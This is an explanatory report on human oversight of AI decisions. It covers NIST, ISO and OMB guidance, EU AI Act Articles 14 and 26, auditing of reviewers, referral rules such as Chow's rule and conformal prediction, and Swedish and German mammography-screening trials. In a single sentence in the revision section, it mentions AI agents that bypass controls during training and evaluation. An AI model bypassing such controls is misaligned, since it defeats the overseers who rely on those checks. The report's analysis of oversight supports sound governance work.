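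There are good reasons not to set one target catch rate for everybody. A rate that is acceptable for a spam filter could be terrible for a head-scan tool. Reviewers could also meet a target in harmful ways. If every decision is yes or no, a reviewer who reversed all 10,000 referred cases would have a catch rate of 100%, but would make 8,800 correct decisions wrong.

Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a more detailed version of the NIST framework for the financial sector, which a partnership led by the US Treasury announced in February 2026. The partnership's members include executives from over 100 financial institutions. This version, also voluntary, has 230 controls that community and multinational banks can scale to their needs, and it gives examples of "effective evidence" that an organisation has put each control into practice.

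NIST takes a similar approach to testing in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

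These arguments support flexibility about the target, but they are a much weaker case for not measuring reviewers at all. NIST could ask organisations to record how often reviewers catch errors and how often they replace a right output with a wrong one, and leave each organisation to justify its figures. Testing reviewers with planted errors takes up their time, and a small office might need months to collect enough results. For high-stakes uses, finding out whether the review works seems worth that time.

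Voluntary guidance can still influence organisations through their customers and regulators. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) observes that outsiders tend to see organisations as more secure and responsible when they follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance, which is also voluntary for most of them. The AI framework may well have the same effect, but a customer who hears that both offices follow it still won't know which has the better reviewers.

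### The revision, and a new name for AI

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (March 2026), an article from a seller of compliance templates, attributes the revision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and predicts that the four functions will remain. No new version had appeared when the article was published, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the revision as under way after April 2026.

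On 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* that NIST would develop a "profile", or version of the framework, for critical infrastructure such as power grids. Their examples include plant-monitoring systems that watch for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified them, robots with separate fail-safe controllers, and software that "degrade[s] gracefully" in adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors. These features would help most when a system can sense that something is wrong. The note sets no requirements, and NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile yet.

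ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes proposed templates for public documentation, which could give organisations a common format for the limits they record under Map 2.2. NIST also plans to update its incident-response guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a workshop for that project warned that some agent failures may happen faster than people can react. NIST and two security agencies have separately issued voluntary practices for AI agents that bypass controls during training and evaluation.

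Newer federal documents may not use the term "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead, though they need not change older regulations, contracts and historical documents. The order uses the new term for the same technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that superintelligence elsewhere means a theoretical AI that surpasses people in every domain. A federal report on an "SI incident" could therefore be about an ordinary chatbot or a tool that sorts benefit claims.

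### What a certificate covers

An organisation that wants outside confirmation of its procedures can use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives its scope as organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. *Milestone in AI Governance Published by ISO and IEC*, from the audit firm BABL AI, explains that the standard requires an "AI management system", meaning the structures, policies and procedures for managing AI risks. The organisation must maintain this system and keep improving it.

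Auditors can certify organisations against the standard. According to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025, and a companion standard from the same year sets rules for the bodies that do the audits. A certificate covers the organisation's management system and doesn't guarantee individual outputs. An auditor can check that an office has a review procedure and that its staff follow it, but both offices with 2,000 errors could probably pass.

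ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, deals with oversight more directly. It covers human control and monitoring throughout a system's life and applies to all types of organisation. The listing by the German standards body DIN, *Information technology* (2025), dates the draft to November 2025 and gives 16 February 2026 as the deadline for comments. The draft then reached its final vote, and ISO has since listed it as "under publication", with production steps that take up to seven weeks. Because it is guidance, it will probably recommend ways to arrange oversight rather than set a minimum level of performance for reviewers.

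### Duties on federal agencies

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and the ISO standards do not by themselves oblige anyone to oversee an AI system. But *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to follow seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues policy to agencies on the president's behalf.

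Under US federal guidance, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency cannot avoid this label simply by having a person approve each decision. The label does not apply if the output is only a minor factor, for example if a caseworker consults a risk score but relies mainly on the claimant's documents. The classification therefore depends on how caseworkers use the score, which the agency may not know. For some uses, including patient diagnosis, an agency must presume that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision, and must put any contrary conclusion in writing.

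Ongoing monitoring is the duty most relevant to undetected errors. Agencies must conduct testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", and design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system or its setting. They must also train the people who operate the system and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", though Vought does not define what is suitable. A fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm is required only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". He gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately and cannot wait for human approval. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and is accountable for it.

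Under the memorandum, agencies should give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies may use an existing appeals process for this. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who never gets a review probably cannot rely on the memorandum in court.

The evidence agencies must produce is more specific than anything in the NIST outcomes. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it, which at least records who made the decision. But none of the seven practices sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an agency whose reviewers miss most errors could still comply.

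Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Unless a later memorandum has replaced this one, that duty now applies, with several exceptions. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows.

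### Triggers, people and proof

Only some of the triggers below can expose an error that the system has missed. These include checks against later evidence, periodic human review and complaints, but affected people will only complain about an error if they suspect one. The NIST entries include suggestions from the Playbook.

| Source and duty | What triggers human action | Who must act | What proof is asked for |
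|---|---|---|---|
| NIST: monitoring (Measure 2.4) | Unusual data, or outputs that later prove wrong | Trained overseers chosen by the organisation | Record of how live results differ from test results |
| NIST: safe failure (Measure 2.6) | A system failure, especially beyond known limits | Whoever the organisation's incident plan names | Conditions in which tests showed safe failure; response times |
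| NIST: shutdown (Manage 2.4) | Results inconsistent with the intended use | People with assigned responsibility | Record and review of each bypass or shutdown |
| NIST: reports and appeals (Measure 3.3, Manage 4.1) | A report or appeal from a user or affected person | Whoever the organisation chooses | Feedback included in evaluation metrics |
| BABL AI on ISO/IEC 42001: management system | Whatever the organisation's procedures specify | People those procedures name | Evidence of a working management system, if it seeks a certificate |
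| Vought: monitoring | Adverse impacts, unforeseen circumstances or changes after deployment | The agency | Documentation of the system and its use |
| Vought: oversight and fail-safe | Left to the agency | Trained operators and accountable officials | Documented compliance, or a waiver |
| Vought: human review and appeal | A negative impact on an individual | The agency's reviewers | Documented compliance, or a waiver |
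| Vought: stopping use | Failure to meet the minimum practices | The agency | None specified for the shutdown itself |

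## What the EU AI Act and its draft standard require

The minimum practices in Vought's memorandum bind only US federal agencies. The EU's AI Act also binds private companies. Its main oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The Act divides responsibilities between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

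Suppose a supermarket chain receives 20,000 job applications a year and scores them with an AI filter from a software company. The filter rejects 15,000 applicants, including 600 who meet the chain's own criteria. Many of the 600 have foreign vocational certificates that the filter misreads. Their scores are as close to zero as the other rejected applicants' scores, so recruiters have no reason to look at them again. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

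### What the provider must build

Article 14 first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14(2) emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Those requirements still apply, so the software company must test its filter on foreign certificates even though a recruiter will oversee it.

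Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company could make the filter hold every rejection letter until a recruiter approves it. It could instead write in the instructions that the chain should check a sample of rejections every week. That is much cheaper for the software company but achieves nothing if the chain has no staff to do the checks.

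Article 14(4)(a) requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, links this to software that tracks whether a model is getting worse. Such tracking would show nothing unusual here, because the filter has misread foreign certificates since its first day.

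Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This wording is weak, because a recruiter who has attended a talk on automation bias is aware of it and may still accept every score.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), goes further in a non-binding guide, suggesting that providers add a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The mode should work only in test environments, since planted errors could cause real errors in live use. Deployers would use it before launch and in training, and analyse how people respond. The chain could give its recruiters a test batch that includes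 qualified applicants with near-zero scores.

Point (c) covers interpreting the output correctly. AESIA recommends that explanations use language suited to each reader and include what would have changed the result. A recruiter who knows an applicant's certificate is recognised could quickly spot the filter's mistake from a note that the applicant "would have passed with a recognised certificate", but only if she opens the file.

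Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. In its examples, an official sets the final amount of aid for each family, and a doctor validates each insulin dose before the patient takes it. AESIA is wary of systems that act before anyone reviews the decision, because harm to people's rights can be hard to undo.

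If the chain followed this advice, approving 15,000 rejections at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours. At 30 seconds each it would take 125 hours, but few recruiters would look up a foreign certificate in 30 seconds. Baum and Laux argue that people who supervise a system well without approving each decision may protect those affected better than people who merely take part in every decision.

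In the same 125 hours, recruiters could carefully read 1,500 rejected applications, which would include about 60 of the 600 mistakes. Quick approvals would directly help more applicants if they caught over 10% of the mistakes. But recruiters who read carefully are more likely to notice that the mistakes have a common cause, and the chain could then search all the rejections for foreign certificates.

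AESIA also advises that the system record both what it proposed or did and what the person finally decided. The chain could then count overrides, though a low count might mean that the filter is nearly always right or that recruiters accept whatever it gives them.

Finally, point (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. AESIA wants every system, whatever its level of autonomy, to allow immediate deactivation and to have a plan for continuing the work. Stopping the filter is easy because applications can usually wait a few days in a queue, but somebody has to know there is a reason to stop it.

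### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems*, this is the only case where the Act expressly requires a person to take part in each decision.

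The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer rejects 80% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both reviewers confirm 40 false matches. But if the second reviewer confirms half of the 200 that the first wrongly confirmed, 100 get through. Two people looking at the same blurred picture and the same high score may well be misled in the same way, much as language models often choose the same wrong answer. The rule also cannot help when the software fails to recognise someone, because there is no match to check.

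### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the chain, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reinstate an applicant arguably lacks that authority. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, also lists duties to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

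In Principle points out that no provision plainly requires deployers to oversee the system. Article 26(2) specifies what kind of people should do the oversight, Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and Article 14(5) expressly requires human checks for only one kind of system. Read literally, the Act might therefore allow a deployer to have no oversight at all.

In Principle nevertheless concludes that the duty exists. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and to describe in that assessment how they carry out oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The Act's preamble treats oversight as necessary for reducing risk. This reading seems right, but it makes the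 chain's duties depend heavily on what the software company writes. If the instructions don't mention checking rejected applications, the chain could follow them fully and still miss all 600 mistakes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change Articles 14 and 26, so the chain still has to choose competent people as overseers. The European Commission must now write guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 14, and these could settle the argument over the deployer's duty.

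The duty to suspend use depends on someone finding a problem, as do the shutdown thresholds that NIST recommends. If a recruiter found ten qualified applicants with foreign certificates among the rejections, the chain would have good reason to stop using the system. Articles 72 and 73 separately require providers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents.

### Which systems, and from when

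None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for many of them, but the European Union postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. There are now two main dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include hiring, credit scoring, education, decisions on public benefits and remote biometric identification.
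- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component, and the product must require an outside assessment.

The 2027 date therefore applies to the recruitment filter and to an office that uses AI to decide benefit claims. The head-scan tool from the earlier examples would probably fall under the 2028 date as a medical device. But the Commission may limit some requirements, including Article 14, for Annex I products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

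Article 14 does not directly bind makers of cars and aircraft, because those products are in Section B of Annex I. The EU plans to put corresponding requirements into the laws for those sectors. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B too. The Commission must add rules on high-risk AI to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same design. If the software company sells its first copy of the filter on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that design without meeting Article 14, and the chain can use it without meeting Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

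The Act also lets a provider argue that an Annex III system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider has to document its reasoning. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines still treat a system as high-risk when the person checking its results has no real influence over the results. The software company couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter click "confirm" on rejections she has no power to change.

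### From the law to engineering

Article 14 does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to react or how many alerts one person can handle. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that fill in such details. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the legal requirements it covers.

AESIA and VDE both expected one standard to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but it has since been split into parts. The May draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, and human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the oversight draft as mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. The German listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*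 (2026), gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for comments.

The final version of the standard could follow fairly quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC agreed to let key AI standards skip the usual formal vote if the vote at the comment stage is positive.

The headings in DIN's contents list show which parts of Article 14 the draft addresses. The last column gives a question that each group of headings raises for a designer.

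| Article 14 | Headings in the draft | Question for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that suit the risk and autonomy | Reaction timeframe; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention; overload and conflict | Can this person act in time, with this many cases? |
| Measures for the deployer to carry out | Conditions for deployer-implemented measures; limitations on residual risk | How much risk can the provider leave to its customers? |
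| Awareness of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias | Do overseers notice wrong outputs? |
| Correct interpretation | Output interpretation support; training material | What does an overseer need to see and learn? |
| Power to change the output or stop the system | Disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition | What happens to the case after each of these? |
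| Two people for a biometric match | Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs; reviewer independence | Can anyone use a match before both people confirm it? |

In AESIA's insulin example, a doctor can validate the daily dose, but a doctor can't validate every adjustment by a pump that changes the dose every few minutes. Such a pump falls under the heading on infeasible real-time intervention, and its designer has to rely on something else, such as fixed limits on the dose.

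The draft also has separate headings for disregard, override and reverse. In the ordinary sense of the words, a recruiter disregards the filter if she ignores the score and reads the application herself. She overrides it if she changes a rejection to an invitation before the letter goes out. She reverses a rejection if she undoes it after the applicant has received it, which may be impossible if the chain has already filled the job. The safe state also has to be chosen carefully, because stopping the filter makes things worse if the software then treats every unscored application as rejected.

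The contents list groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. An alert would not help the 600 applicants, because the filter registers no uncertainty about them. Someone continuously monitoring a dashboard would see the filter reject 75% of applications, the same as every other month.

Retrospective review has a better chance of finding the mistakes. A random sample of 300 rejected applications would take 25 hours to read and should include about 12 mistakes. If a reviewer recognised even half of them, and most of those involved foreign certificates, the chain would know to check the applications with foreign certificates among the other 14,700.

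### Checklists or experiments

The Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how an auditor should test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseers have been told about automation bias. Or researchers could run an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set time, and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

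Checklists are inexpensive and familiar from other kinds of audit. But the chain could tick every box even if its recruiters missed all 600 mistakes. It is also hard to decide how detailed a checklist should be, such as whether it should set a maximum shift length or specify the skills an overseer needs.

Experiments measure what the Act is supposed to achieve, but Langer and colleagues see several problems with them. They take time and expertise that a small business may not have. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. For some risks, nobody can say for certain which outputs are wrong. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy at once, so someone must choose one before an experiment can measure whether overseers catch unfair rejections.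 Baum and Laux similarly note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

The experiments may also be unrealistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. Artificial tasks are hard to avoid when mistakes are rare. Only one in 25 of the filter's rejections is a mistake, so a recruiter would have to read 1,250 realistic files to come across 50 mistakes, which would take about 104 hours. If the testers made half of the files wrong, she would need to read only 100, which would take just over eight hours. But she would probably look harder than she does in her normal work, because she would be finding a mistake in every other file.

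Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear result. Under that rule, the supermarket chain would not need an experiment, because it clearly passes the checklist. As with the NIST framework, it would be better to test overseers wherever the stakes are high, even if the paperwork looks good.

Such a test can be smaller than a full research study. If a recruiter catches 35 out of 50 planted mistakes, her true catch rate is probably between about 56% and 81%. That range is too wide to show which of two similar interfaces works better, but it easily distinguishes her from a colleague who catches 20%. AESIA's forced-error mode would give deployers a ready-made way to run the test.

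Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify it afterwards as the best possible option. A measured catch rate would make such a justification harder, even with no official minimum. The software company could keep the cost down for small customers by running one test with recruiters from several of them. A customer whose recruiters have far less time per application would still need its own test.

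## How systems refer uncertain cases to people

A recruiter who is very good at catching errors helps only the applicants whose files she opens. In many organisations, software largely chooses those files by referring the cases it scores as uncertain and deciding the rest alone. The right cut-off for referral depends on how much harm errors do and how much work reviews take.

### Chow's rule

Work on referral usually starts from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which analysed character-recognition machines that could decline to answer. Technical papers still call a referral a "rejection". Under Chow's rule, which *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states as a theorem, a system refers a case whenever the expected loss from its own answer is at least the loss assigned to referring it.

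Suppose a wrong decision on a benefit claim costs 100 units and a review costs 5. If the system has a probability *p* of being wrong, letting it decide costs 100*p* on average. The office should refer the claim if 100*p* is more than 5, so if *p* is above 5%.

Confidence scores only need to be accurate enough to place a case on the correct side of the referral threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a review is a fifth as bad as an error. The system therefore decides alone when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right, so confusing 88% with 96% doesn't change what it does.

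The rule fails when a score is on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims with foreign documents, and the system gives each a 2% chance of error, but 8% of its decisions on them are wrong. Based on the scores, the expected cost of deciding automatically is 2 per claim, so the system refers none of them. The actual cost averages 8 per claim, or 80,000 for 800 wrong decisions, while competent reviewers could have checked every claim for 50,000. Lowering the cut-off from 5% to 3% would add other claims to the queue but none of these.

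Researchers have long known about this weakness. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities. It cites Fumera and others, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off and proposed separate cut-offs for different classes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. Separate cut-offs are useful if somebody has measured the error rate in each class. An office that knew about the 8% could simply send every claim with foreign documents to a person.

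### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of cases that a system decides alone. Lowering the cut-off reduces coverage and, if the scores are informative, also reduces the error rate among the cases the system keeps. Plotting that error rate against coverage shows how it changes as more cases are referred. The first two rows below come from the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, and the other two are a plausible continuation.

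| Coverage | Cases referred | Errors among cases the system keeps | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2,000 | 2.00% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 800 | 0.89% |
| 80% | 20,000 | 450 | 0.56% |
| 70% | 30,000 | 300 | 0.43% |

The first 10,000 referrals contain 1,200 errors. If reviewers correct all of them, the office spends 50,000 on reviews and avoids errors that would have cost 120,000. The next 10,000 referrals also cost 50,000 to review but contain only 350 errors, worth 35,000, so the office should stop referring cases at around 90% coverage. If it chose cases at random instead, the error rate among the cases it didn't refer would stay at 2% however many it referred.

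To draw this curve, an office has to check some of the unreferred decisions to find out which were wrong. A supplier may provide a curve from its own test cases, but these may not resemble the office's claims. The curve also shows only average error rates. At 90% coverage, the error rate is 0.89% whether the 800 remaining errors are spread over all 90,000 decisions or all fall among the 10,000 claims with foreign documents.

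### Conformal prediction

With *conformal prediction*, the system returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

To get this guarantee, a developer takes, say, 999 past cases with known answers that the system did not train on. For each, she measures the system's error, such as one minus the probability it gave to the right answer. She sorts the 999 errors and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose error would be no larger than the cut-off. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted share of misses *α*, the cut-off is the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

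The guarantee follows from how the new case ranks among the past ones. If it comes from the same source as they do, its result is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among theirs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th. An overconfident model produces bigger sets, but the guarantee still holds. This reasoning depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the past ones. A new scanner or a new type of patient can break that assumption.

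A hospital could let the head-scan tool decide alone when its set has one answer and refer the scan to a radiologist when the set contains both "bleed" and "no bleed". Suppose the tool processes 10,000 scans with a 95% guarantee, which permits 500 misses, and 2,000 of the sets contain both answers. Those 2,000 sets always include the truth, so any misses are among the other 8,000. The tool could therefore be wrong on up to 500 of the 8,000 scans that no radiologist reads, or 6.25%.

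Rare conditions make the problem worse. If only 2% of patients have a bleed, a tool that always answered "no bleed" would be right 98% of the time, so it would meet the 95% guarantee while missing every bleed. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off using scans with confirmed bleeds. She needs at least 19 of them for a 95% guarantee, and many more for a cut-off that doesn't depend heavily on which scans she collected. Bleeds that nobody noticed will still be in her records as healthy scans.

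### Learning to defer

In its simple form, Chow's rule assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get a share *q* of a certain type of case wrong, a review costs 5 + 100*q* on average, and referral is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than 5% + *q*.

*Learning to defer* builds this comparison into the system's training. The developer uses cases with known answers and records of what people decided, so the system learns where people tend to make errors as well as where it does. Suppose the head-scan tool has a 10% chance of error on each of two scans. Radiologists misread 2% of scans like the first, so a review costs 7 on average and the tool should refer it. The second scan is of a patient who has had brain surgery, and radiologists misread 12% of such scans. A review then costs 17 on average, so the tool should handle the scan itself, although the simple rule would refer both.

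Learning to defer could save many wasted reviews, but it requires data that most organisations lack. A hospital needs scans for which it knows both the correct diagnosis and what radiologists concluded without seeing the tool's answer. The records may also not show how current staff perform, or how staff perform when tired. If the tool underestimates its chance of error on an unfamiliar type of scan, it will still keep the scan rather than refer it, and it may do so more often where radiologists have a poor record.

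### The Swedish trial

Breast-cancer screening offers some of the best evidence on referral by score, partly because researchers can follow the women afterwards and count the cancers that screening missed. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which mammograms need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system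 also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were meant to display the marks only after reading the images themselves.

Radiologists read every examination, so the system never cleared a woman on its own. It failed to process 342 examinations, which went to two readers as usual. These failures were easy to handle because staff could tell from the missing scores which examinations were affected.

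Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the results for *interval cancers* in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
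|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

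Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers. It does not prove that AI reduced them, because the range includes no difference.

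Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those earlier may have helped. Some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, but 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of that type never do. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

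The trial also changed two things at once. Radiologists in the AI group often worked without a second reader, but had the scores and marks to help them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If that applies here, removing the second reader probably reduced the number of cancers found, and the scores and marks more than made up for it. A hospital that copied the referral rule but hid the marks might get worse results than the trial.

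Lång and colleagues had earlier analysed results for the first 80,033 women in the trial, including how many cancers radiologists found at each score level in the AI group.

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Women for each cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The cancers are clearly concentrated among examinations with higher scores. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading examinations with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer found. By Chow's rule, that reading is worthwhile if missing such a cancer is worse than having to do about 5,000 readings. A health service might well accept that workload for the first reader. A second reader would find even fewer cancers, so the case for having only one reader for these examinations seems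 strong.

### The German study and its safety net

The PRAIM study in Germany was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed mammograms from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, whatever its AI score. For each examination, each radiologist could choose whether to use a viewer with AI from Vara, a company whose staff were among the researchers. At least one of the two radiologists used the viewer for 260,739 examinations, which the study counted as AI-supported.

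The system tagged 56.7% of all examinations as "normal". Another 1.5% or so were suspicious enough to activate a *safety net*. The radiologist first read such an examination without help. If she judged it normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she could change her decision or keep it. Unlike most referral rules, the safety net protects people from the radiologist's errors rather than the machine's.

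In the AI group, 3,959 examinations met the threshold for the safety net. Radiologists judged 2,233 of them normal and then saw the alert. They accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Responding to an alert about one examination is much easier for a radiologist than following a general instruction to be careful, and the alert arrives after she has formed her own opinion. But radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of those women had cancer.

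After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The safety net accounts for about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

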